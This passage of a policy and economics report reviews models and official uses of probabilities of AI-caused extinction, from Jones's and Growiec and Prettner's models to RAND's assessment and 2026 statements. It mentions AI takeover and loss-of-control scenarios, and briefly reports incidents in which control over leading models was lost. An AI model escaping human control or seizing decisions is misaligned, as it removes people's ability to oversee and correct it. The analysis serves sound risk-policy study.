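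Jones tested his assumptions with ten million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. These results depend on the ranges he chose. He drew the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, so only one run in twenty had a risk below 0.1%. If he had treated a risk around 0.01% as being as plausible as one around 1%, the best spending would have been zero in many more runs. Extending the range to 10% raises average spending to 20.7% of GDP.

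Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper, noted the huge uncertainty about its inputs but praised Jones for pursuing an important question despite the lack of data. That praise is fair, provided readers know which numbers are assumptions. The newspaper DT Next reported that Jones "gathered estimates, or guesstimates" of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. He cited some, but the 15.8% comes from his own figure of 1%.

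### Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask both of Jones's questions: how much risk people should accept for faster growth, and how much they should pay to avoid it. They divide the danger into four steps. AI able to do all valuable work arrives (*p*₁), it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), and its goals turn out to conflict with human wellbeing (*p*₃). If its goals are right at first, people may still be unable to correct them later (*p*₄). The probability of doom is

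*p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄].

Growiec and Prettner take their overall estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, using those of eight well-known people and the superforecasters. Nobody had asked these people for the four separate probabilities, so Growiec and Prettner choose values that roughly reproduce each total, and warn readers not to attribute the values to the people named. They are less careful with Ord's estimate, citing his one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of "human extinction by 2100".

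The component probabilities that Growiec and Prettner invented affect their results more than the published totals do. For the superforecasters' total of 0.38%, they use 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. For Elon Musk, they use 100%, 80%, 10% and 10%, which gives 15%. Their calculation of what people should pay starts after an AI takeover, so it uses only the last two probabilities. These are the same in both cases, so the payment is also the same, 94% of consumption every year, although Musk's total is 40 times the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters had instead meant a 19% chance of takeover and 1% for each of the last two probabilities, the total would still be 0.38%, but the payment would fall to 25%.

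Both payments are for removing the whole risk, and both assume log utility, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year. At that growth rate, people who gave up 94% of their consumption would be back at today's level in about nine years, so the payments are less absurd than they sound. But the result depends heavily on growth that nobody has seen. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but unlike Jones, they don't model how much risk a given research budget would remove.

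On the other question, they conclude that people should accept an AI takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. In one place the paper gives this as 0.0028%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the decimal 0.0028. The 0.28% limit assumes a risk aversion of 1.5. The limit is 45% at a risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% at 2. Raising growth from 10% to 30% a year lifts the limit only from 0.18% to 0.28%. Cutting the last two probabilities from 10% to 1% each would not change the decision at a risk aversion of 1.5, but a second tenfold cut would.

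### Models from 2026

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that the benefits of AI may come later than its dangers. Growth can't speed up much until AI does nearly every step of production, but an attacker needs to break only one weak link, such as a financial system or a virology laboratory. If so, the tradeoff in his 2023 model gets worse, since people would face the risk before they received most of the growth.

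Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who promises to limit both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and how long development is delayed. The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. This figure covers 18 months of development at full speed, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything.

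Without any safety research, the danger from the final model would be 57 times the limit. Gan calculates that halving the danger takes at least 2.9 months if a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety, so the roughly 5.8 halvings needed to reach the limit take at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no laboratory can keep both promises. If it is 69% as productive, a laboratory that spends the first year entirely on safety can keep them. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

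Gan acknowledges lower estimates, including 25% by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and 5% to 10% from surveys of researchers. Running the model with 25%, 10% and 5% leaves the required productivity unchanged, but only because Gan also lowers the permitted monthly risk in proportion. If the regulator kept the original limit and the chance of catastrophe was 5%, the minimum learning time would fall from 17.2 months to about three, and research would need to be only about a tenth as productive as Gan assumes.

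The productivity figure also comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan derives it from the project's judgment that a regime of safety checks would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Another model from late 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites forecasts by the same project and Samotsvety, so any agreement between the two papers may partly reflect shared sources.

### Thorstad on high risk and low reward

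Many people who want to prevent extinction count the value of all future generations, which Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out. In Thorstad's simple model from *High risk, low reward*, a higher risk makes the future worth less, which weakens this case. The argument has four premises:

1. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*.
2. The risk of catastrophe, *r*, is the same in every century.
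3. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.
4. People can reduce the risk only in their own century, by some fraction *f*.

From the first three premises, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and everything expected to follow. Cutting the risk by the fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The value of the cut is therefore

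*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Cutting extinction risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, because a higher risk means there is more to prevent but a shorter future to save. If people can instead cut the risk by a fixed amount, such as 0.1 percentage points, the cut is worth a hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%.

Defenders can reject the first premise by assuming that later centuries will be better or more populous, or the fourth by assuming that action now makes every later century safer. Both changes raise the value of a 10% cut in risk, measured here in centuries like the present one, but they raise it far more for people who think the risk is low.

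| Assumption | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| The cut applies in every century | 0.6 | 5.6 | 56 |

Thorstad doubts that dropping the third premise, by counting catastrophes that people survive, would help the case either.

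The best reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which rejects the second premise. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts for five centuries, the same cut is worth 82. Here a higher present risk does make prevention more valuable, since the cut would be worth only 20 centuries if this century's risk were 2%. But if the risk falls from 20% this century to only 1% in each later one, the cut is worth just 2 centuries.

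Economists have offered one reason to expect existential risk to fall. Growiec and Prettner describe an "existential risk Kuznets curve", from work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, in which economic growth first raises the risk and then makes people rich enough to pay for safety. In a later version of that model, humanity avoids eventual extinction only if the share of output devoted to safety rises towards 100% fast enough. The mechanism is plausible, but it requires countries to cooperate and to be willing to spend more on safety than they currently budget.

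In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner conclude, much as Thorstad does, that the greater the threat of extinction, the less reason people have to invest in avoiding it. People can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children, but not for the risk of extinction, so the chance of extinction makes everyone value the future less. This conclusion, like Thorstad's, depends heavily on how much of the risk would remain whatever people did.

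Neither argument weakens Shulman and Thornley's analysis or Jones's 2025 baseline much, because both count only people who are already alive. At a constant extinction risk of 20% a century, a person with 40 years left would lose only about 4% of those years on average. The benefits in both analyses therefore keep rising almost in proportion to the risk.

### Thresholds in place of estimates

Some of these models need a probability to produce a sum of money, such as Jones's 15.8% of GDP. Others give the probability at which the best decision changes, and a reader then only has to judge which side of it the real risk is on. Jones takes this approach in the second half of *The A.I. Dilemma*, where he asks how large a one-time risk people should accept for the benefits of AI, and so avoids having to choose an annual figure. The other models can also yield thresholds:

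| Decision | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Fund Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme | It lowers the ten-year risk by 0.062 points with their cautious values, or 0.025 points with their realistic values for lives and discounting |
| Use the AI in Jones's 2023 model at all | Annual risk below 1.7% |
| Spend anything on safety in Jones's 2025 model | Ten-year risk above 0.24% |
| Accept an AI takeover in Growiec and Prettner's model | Immediate risk below 0.28%, with a risk aversion of 1.5 |

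A threshold is useful when every plausible estimate falls on the same side of it. In Jones's 2025 model, the threshold for spending anything on safety is a ten-year risk of 0.24%, so someone unsure whether the risk is 1% or 5% can decide to spend without settling which is right. The XPT's two groups gave estimates of 0.05% and 0.39% a decade, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so whether to spend depends on which estimate is used.

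Thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. The 0.24% threshold would be five times as high if safety spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. Growiec and Prettner's threshold varies more with risk aversion than most published estimates of p(doom) differ from one another, so people may find it harder to agree on the threshold than on the risk.

Cheap precautions are worthwhile at much smaller reductions in risk than expensive ones. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI safety and governance would pay for itself, even with their cautious values, if it lowered the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction through AI at about 1 in 2,000 per decade, so the spending would only have to remove about 3% of that risk.

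## Use by governments and international bodies, 2020 to 2026

Governments have mostly learned of extinction estimates from outside experts who wanted them to act. An estimate cited in an official document shaped the analysis only if a different number would have changed a ranking, budget or recommendation. To show that it changed a decision, a reader needs evidence of what officials would otherwise have done, such as earlier drafts, minutes, or testimony from the people who decided.

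### Ord's evidence to the House of Lords

In October 2020 the UK House of Lords set up a committee on how the government assesses and plans for disasters. Toby Ord submitted *Three lines of defence*, one of the 99 pieces of written evidence the committee received. He wrote that there was "very roughly a one in six chance" of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. An annex reproduced the table from *The Precipice*, with a note that these were "rough personal estimates" and that other experts would differ. The submission thus kept the event, the period and the main caveat from the book.

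Ord used the total risk figure to argue for new risk units in eight parts of government, a senior adviser to oversee them and an independent institute to audit their work, for £8.26 million a year. The proposal doesn't divide the money according to Ord's estimates for the separate dangers. The AI unit would cost about £260,000 a year and the unit for extreme climate change £259,000, although Ord rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as climate change. The similar budgets may be sensible, since both units mainly need a few coordinators.

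The proposal also does not depend on the risk being as high as one in six. A one-in-six risk is about 0.18% a year, or roughly 120,000 expected British deaths a year if the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country. British officials value preventing a death at about £2 million, so preventing four of those deaths a year would cover the proposal's cost. If the risk were a thousand times lower, the new bodies would have to remove about 3% of it to cover their cost.

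The House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. Several people behind the published estimates took part. Martin Rees, who had given civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, was a member, and Piers Millett, who co-wrote the calculation that used the 2008 Oxford survey to estimate the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity, was a witness. Even so, neither the report's summary nor its criticism of official risk assessment contains a probability of human extinction.

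The committee recommended an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, which resembles what Ord wanted. But the paragraphs leading up to that recommendation cite other witnesses, including the former minister Oliver Letwin and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who wanted a body that could hold ministers to account, so the similarity isn't evidence that Ord's one-in-six estimate persuaded anybody. Existential risk researchers can show influence through advice on method. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the report cited Simon Beard's advice, which contained no numbers, that work on future risks should be transparent and open to challenge, and should involve a diverse group of people.

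Ord's figure also reached Parliament through evidence to the joint committee on national security strategy. The Daily Express article *Boris Johnson's National Security Council blasted by MPs* reported this as a warning that "the UK faces" a one in six chance, under a headline about Britain being wiped out. Ord's estimate is for the whole world, and it covers more than extinction. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a briefing on government policy, gave the risk as "as high as one in six", which makes a central estimate sound like an upper limit. Ord, of the Future of Humanity Institute, used the same figure to promote *Future Proof*, a 2021 report urging the government to improve its resilience. The figure in all these documents is Ord's own estimate, so they don't provide independent support for it.

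### A two-year grid

The House of Lords committee's main complaint was about the numbers the government already used. British officials keep a classified list of dangers called the National Security Risk Assessment. For each danger, they describe a reasonable worst case, estimate the chance that it will happen within two years, score its impact and plot the result on a grid. The committee found that the likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for attacks, where there are few statistics.

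The two-year limit leaves extinction almost out of consideration. If Ord's one in six were spread evenly over the century, the risk in any two years would be 0.36%, so an official who accepted his estimate would still rate extinction as unlikely. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer". Millett warned that people who focus on likelihood can forget that some rare events have an impact "so large that we cannot afford to set them aside".

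COVID-19 had just shown how such a list can mislead. The public version from 2017 rated new infectious diseases four out of five for likelihood, the same as pandemic influenza, but it put deaths from a new disease at up to 100, compared with 20,000 to 750,000 from influenza. The likelihood rating was reasonable, but the death toll was more than a thousand times too low. Officials can misjudge an event's consequences as badly as its probability, though much of the debate about extinction estimates concerns probability.

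The committee concluded that many likelihoods "cannot be accurately quantified" and that the grid may give false confidence. It wanted planners to concentrate on consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of electricity, and on the country's capacity to cope with them. Its report also describes a system by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, and Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of it. Renn adds seven properties to probability and damage, including how uncertain the assessment is, how far the harm spreads and whether it is reversible. He then groups dangers that need similar management. Reversibility is particularly relevant to extinction, and a grid of only likelihood and impact doesn't show it.

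### RAND's assessment for the US government

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned RAND to carry it out. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six dangers and gave likelihoods only where they thought this feasible. The table shows their main findings.

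| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain"; depends on human decisions | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for accidents and engineered diseases |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
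| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on their global effects |
| Asteroid or comet | One object about 3 km wide in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |

None of these figures is a probability of extinction. RAND's rate of one supereruption every 15,000 years is about 0.67% a century, while Ord gave a 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe from one over the next century. The two figures are consistent if about one supereruption in 67 would cause an existential catastrophe. A reader who took RAND's figure as an extinction estimate would put the risk about 67 times higher than Ord did.

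Official documents can also contain figures that are hard to reconcile. In evidence to the Lords, Ord put the chance of warming above 6°C at about 5%, whereas RAND put the chance of passing even 4°C below 1%. The improved outlook for emissions and warming that Ord described in 2024 may explain part of the gap, and different time periods could explain more.

Willis and colleagues give two main reasons for not organising the assessment around probabilities. There is too little evidence about many of the dangers, which are either new or last occurred in the distant past. Structured expert panels can sometimes fill such gaps, but the RAND team thought they would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. The team expected to have low confidence in a probability from any source for the foreseeable future.

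The other reason is that the six risks are hard to compare. People usually rank risks by multiplying probability by consequence, but these six come from very different processes and rest on very different evidence. The team thought a ranking by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They instead asked the same questions about each risk: how it could unfold, what it would do to people, ecosystems and societies, what anyone could do about it, and how good the evidence is. An official can then see which part of a disaster experts understand and where someone could intervene.

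Willis and colleagues decline to give a number for AI, but they warn that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability", and their options for reducing the risk include pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. An official with a limited budget can't tell from the assessment whether AI deserves more money than asteroids. They recommend making plans for dangers that have adequate evidence and doing more research on the others. That is prudent, but it could mean that the largest danger gets only research while the best understood one gets equipment. Willis and colleagues recognise this problem and compare it to searching for lost keys only where the light is good.

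Doubts about extinction estimates clearly shaped RAND's assessment, since they are the reason it has no ranking by probability. This does not show whether the assessment changed a government decision. According to its opening pages, it doesn't necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy.

### Official texts without a probability

International documents have used the concept of existential risk more readily than numerical estimates of it. Cremer and Kemp wrote in 2021 that ideas from existential risk research had entered reports by the UN Secretary-General. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024, mentions existential risks but gives no probabilities for them. Governments with very different views of AI or nuclear weapons can agree to such wording, but they would probably have to argue about any figure.

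In 2023, the British government also described the risk in words rather than numbers. A paper on frontier AI by its Office for Science found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable future systems, but noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. "Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "one in ten" because it is compatible with almost any probability above zero. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, described expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI as varying greatly. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had publicly given a personal estimate of 20% for an AI catastrophe, but the report had to represent many experts from many countries and could not easily adopt his figure as its finding. The 2026 edition again describes experts as divided.

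A claim about extinction can change meaning when officials repeat it, even if the claim contains no number. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

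Two weeks later, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or time period and proposes no measures. People who put the risk at 0.1% or at 50% could honestly sign it, so the number of signatures shows how many people consider the danger serious but cannot be converted into an estimate of the risk. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND scientist, misdates the statement to 2024 and cites it directly after surveys in which researchers call extinction plausible, so a reader could easily mistake it for a new result that confirms the surveys.

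Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, quoted the statement in a speech in October 2023, days before hosting the first international summit on AI safety. His government had announced the summit in June, about a week after the statement appeared. The timing makes some influence plausible, but officials may already have been planning the summit. The statement contained no estimate, so any influence it had would have come from its signatories' names and the word "extinction".

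In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They cite "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than anyone can understand or control. The statement doesn't mention extinction or give a probability. Dario Amodei, who has put a 25% chance on things going really badly, signed it. Leaving out a probability makes it easier for people with very different estimates to agree on what they want a government to do.

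### Autumn 2026

The September posts by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger brought an explicit figure to politicians' attention. Axios reported that lawmakers were among those asking why companies were racing towards something their own staff thought could destroy humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators the following week for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". This is reasonable evidence that the warnings helped shape what people discussed, but weaker evidence that the figure did, since Coxon's far more widely read post didn't contain one.

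Later announcements are even harder to connect with an estimate. President Donald Trump announced an AI task force in October, the Washington Examiner reported. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he was concerned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. That is a concern about how control could fail, and it can justify precautions whether the estimated risk is 1% or 20%. Even if Burnham had also quoted a percentage, readers would still need to know whether a lower one would have changed his proposal.

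Both governments also had other reasons to act. The employees' statement was already two months old when Coxon resigned. In early September, the lead author on a survey of national security specialists mentioned recent cybersecurity incidents involving a loss of control over leading models. Officials may well find such observed incidents more persuasive than a stranger's probability estimate. There is not yet good evidence that an extinction estimate prompted either the task force or Burnham's call. Such evidence could be an official's testimony that "more than 10%" had changed the decision, or papers showing that advisers had used the figure to choose between options.

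### The case for a rough number

People who want numbers in policy can cite budget decisions in support. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, told the House of Lords committee that matching resources to each danger's position on the risk grid "makes a lot of sense". That requires some view of how likely each danger is. A finance ministry that pays for flood defences but not for AI safety already has such a view, even if no official has written it down.

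Using numbers would also reveal disagreements that official wording hides. Two advisers may both call a risk "deeply uncertain" when one privately puts it at 0.01% and the other at 20%.

Rough numbers are good enough for some comparisons but not for others. Ord's estimates for AI and asteroids are orders of magnitude apart, but he gives nuclear war and climate change the same 1 in 1,000. A modest error in either figure would mean that one risk is larger than the other, so an official who divided money equally between them on that basis would be relying on accuracy that Ord never claimed.

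### The case against

The main objection is that a number doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. If an official replaced RAND's range for nuclear war, from negligible to over 80%, with its midpoint of about 40%, the new figure would look like a finding even though no method produced it, and it would dominate any calculation that used it. Vallance made a related point about the British grid. Officials estimate the likelihood of attacks and of natural hazards differently, so comparing their positions on the grid directly can produce what he called "a potentially skewed planning and funding system". An extinction table that lists asteroids next to AI has the same problem, but worse.

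Adding up the risk is especially difficult for AI, because an analyst has to list the ways a disaster could happen, and many harms from future systems may be ones that nobody has imagined. A survey respondent can allow for these by giving a higher total, but an official needs to know what could go wrong in order to build a safeguard.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks much of the trouble with expert risk estimates comes from asking for one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a die. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is certain to have a star, so the "Belief" that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might instead answer a different question, how many of the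 sides already seen have stars, and say 1/3.

Lohn suggests that experts should divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. In Lohn's examples, the corresponding probability ignores the ignorance and compares only the first two:

probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*).

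Two experts can then give the same probability and mean nearly opposite things.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

A survey can record the same answer from an expert who claims to understand the danger and thinks it will probably not happen, and from one who has almost no evidence either way. A government might reasonably prepare for the danger in the first case and pay for research in the second.

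The example is convincing, but an expert who can't justify 25% may find it no easier to justify 0.996 for ignorance. Lohn shows how an analyst could adjust the answer by treating an expert as only 30% reliable, but that figure is also a judgment. The brief also shows how easily existential catastrophe is confused with extinction. It first describes the estimates by the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups as probabilities of existential catastrophe, and a few pages later calls one of them a probability of extinction.

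Lohn's practical advice doesn't require the mathematics. When policymakers hear an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, they should also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Asking this about Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" would have led an official to the experiments and arguments behind it.

### How national security specialists respond

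Researchers have begun to ask people close to government for their own estimates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) presents a survey of current and former national security professionals, including retired senior officers and former under secretaries. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported it. Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050.

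This survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, which is about an eightieth of the number in the Forecasting Research Institute's usual definition and very far from extinction. Yet 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% of them put the risk below 5% and still considered it too high or on the limit. Whether the risk is 5% or 20% may matter little to these people, because they would object at a lower figure.

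Other answers are harder to reconcile. A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control, yet most put the chance of 10 million deaths below 5% over a period about 14 years longer. Some may have imagined a single runaway program that does little damage. The survey is better evidence that specialists take the danger seriously than that they agree on what it is. Some respondents also complained that officials depend on companies for technical knowledge and can't evaluate the companies' claims independently.

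Policymakers may be able to agree on action without agreeing on an estimate of the risk. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting of policymakers and experts that included two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could pose significant risks, though they considered the timing uncertain and the term "artificial general intelligence" contested. They discussed how the government could prepare for misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and loss of control. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which laws and policies would best reduce the probability of a catastrophe, which a government needs to know even if it already knows the probability.

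The same gap helps explain why officials make little use of forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, notes that decision-makers can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular measure would change that chance. The review recommends asking for forecasts under different policies. For extinction, that would mean asking experts for their estimate if governments do nothing, and again if they require a specific safety test. The difference between the two estimates would still be a matter of opinion, but it would be relevant to the decision officials have to make.

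RAND's reviewers also suggest treating forecasts as military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for the war without first agreeing on its probability. They choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding, then decide which observations would make them reconsider. For AI, the review's examples include systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Officials can check such events as they happen, which they can't do with a probability of extinction. They would still have to agree beforehand how to respond to each event.
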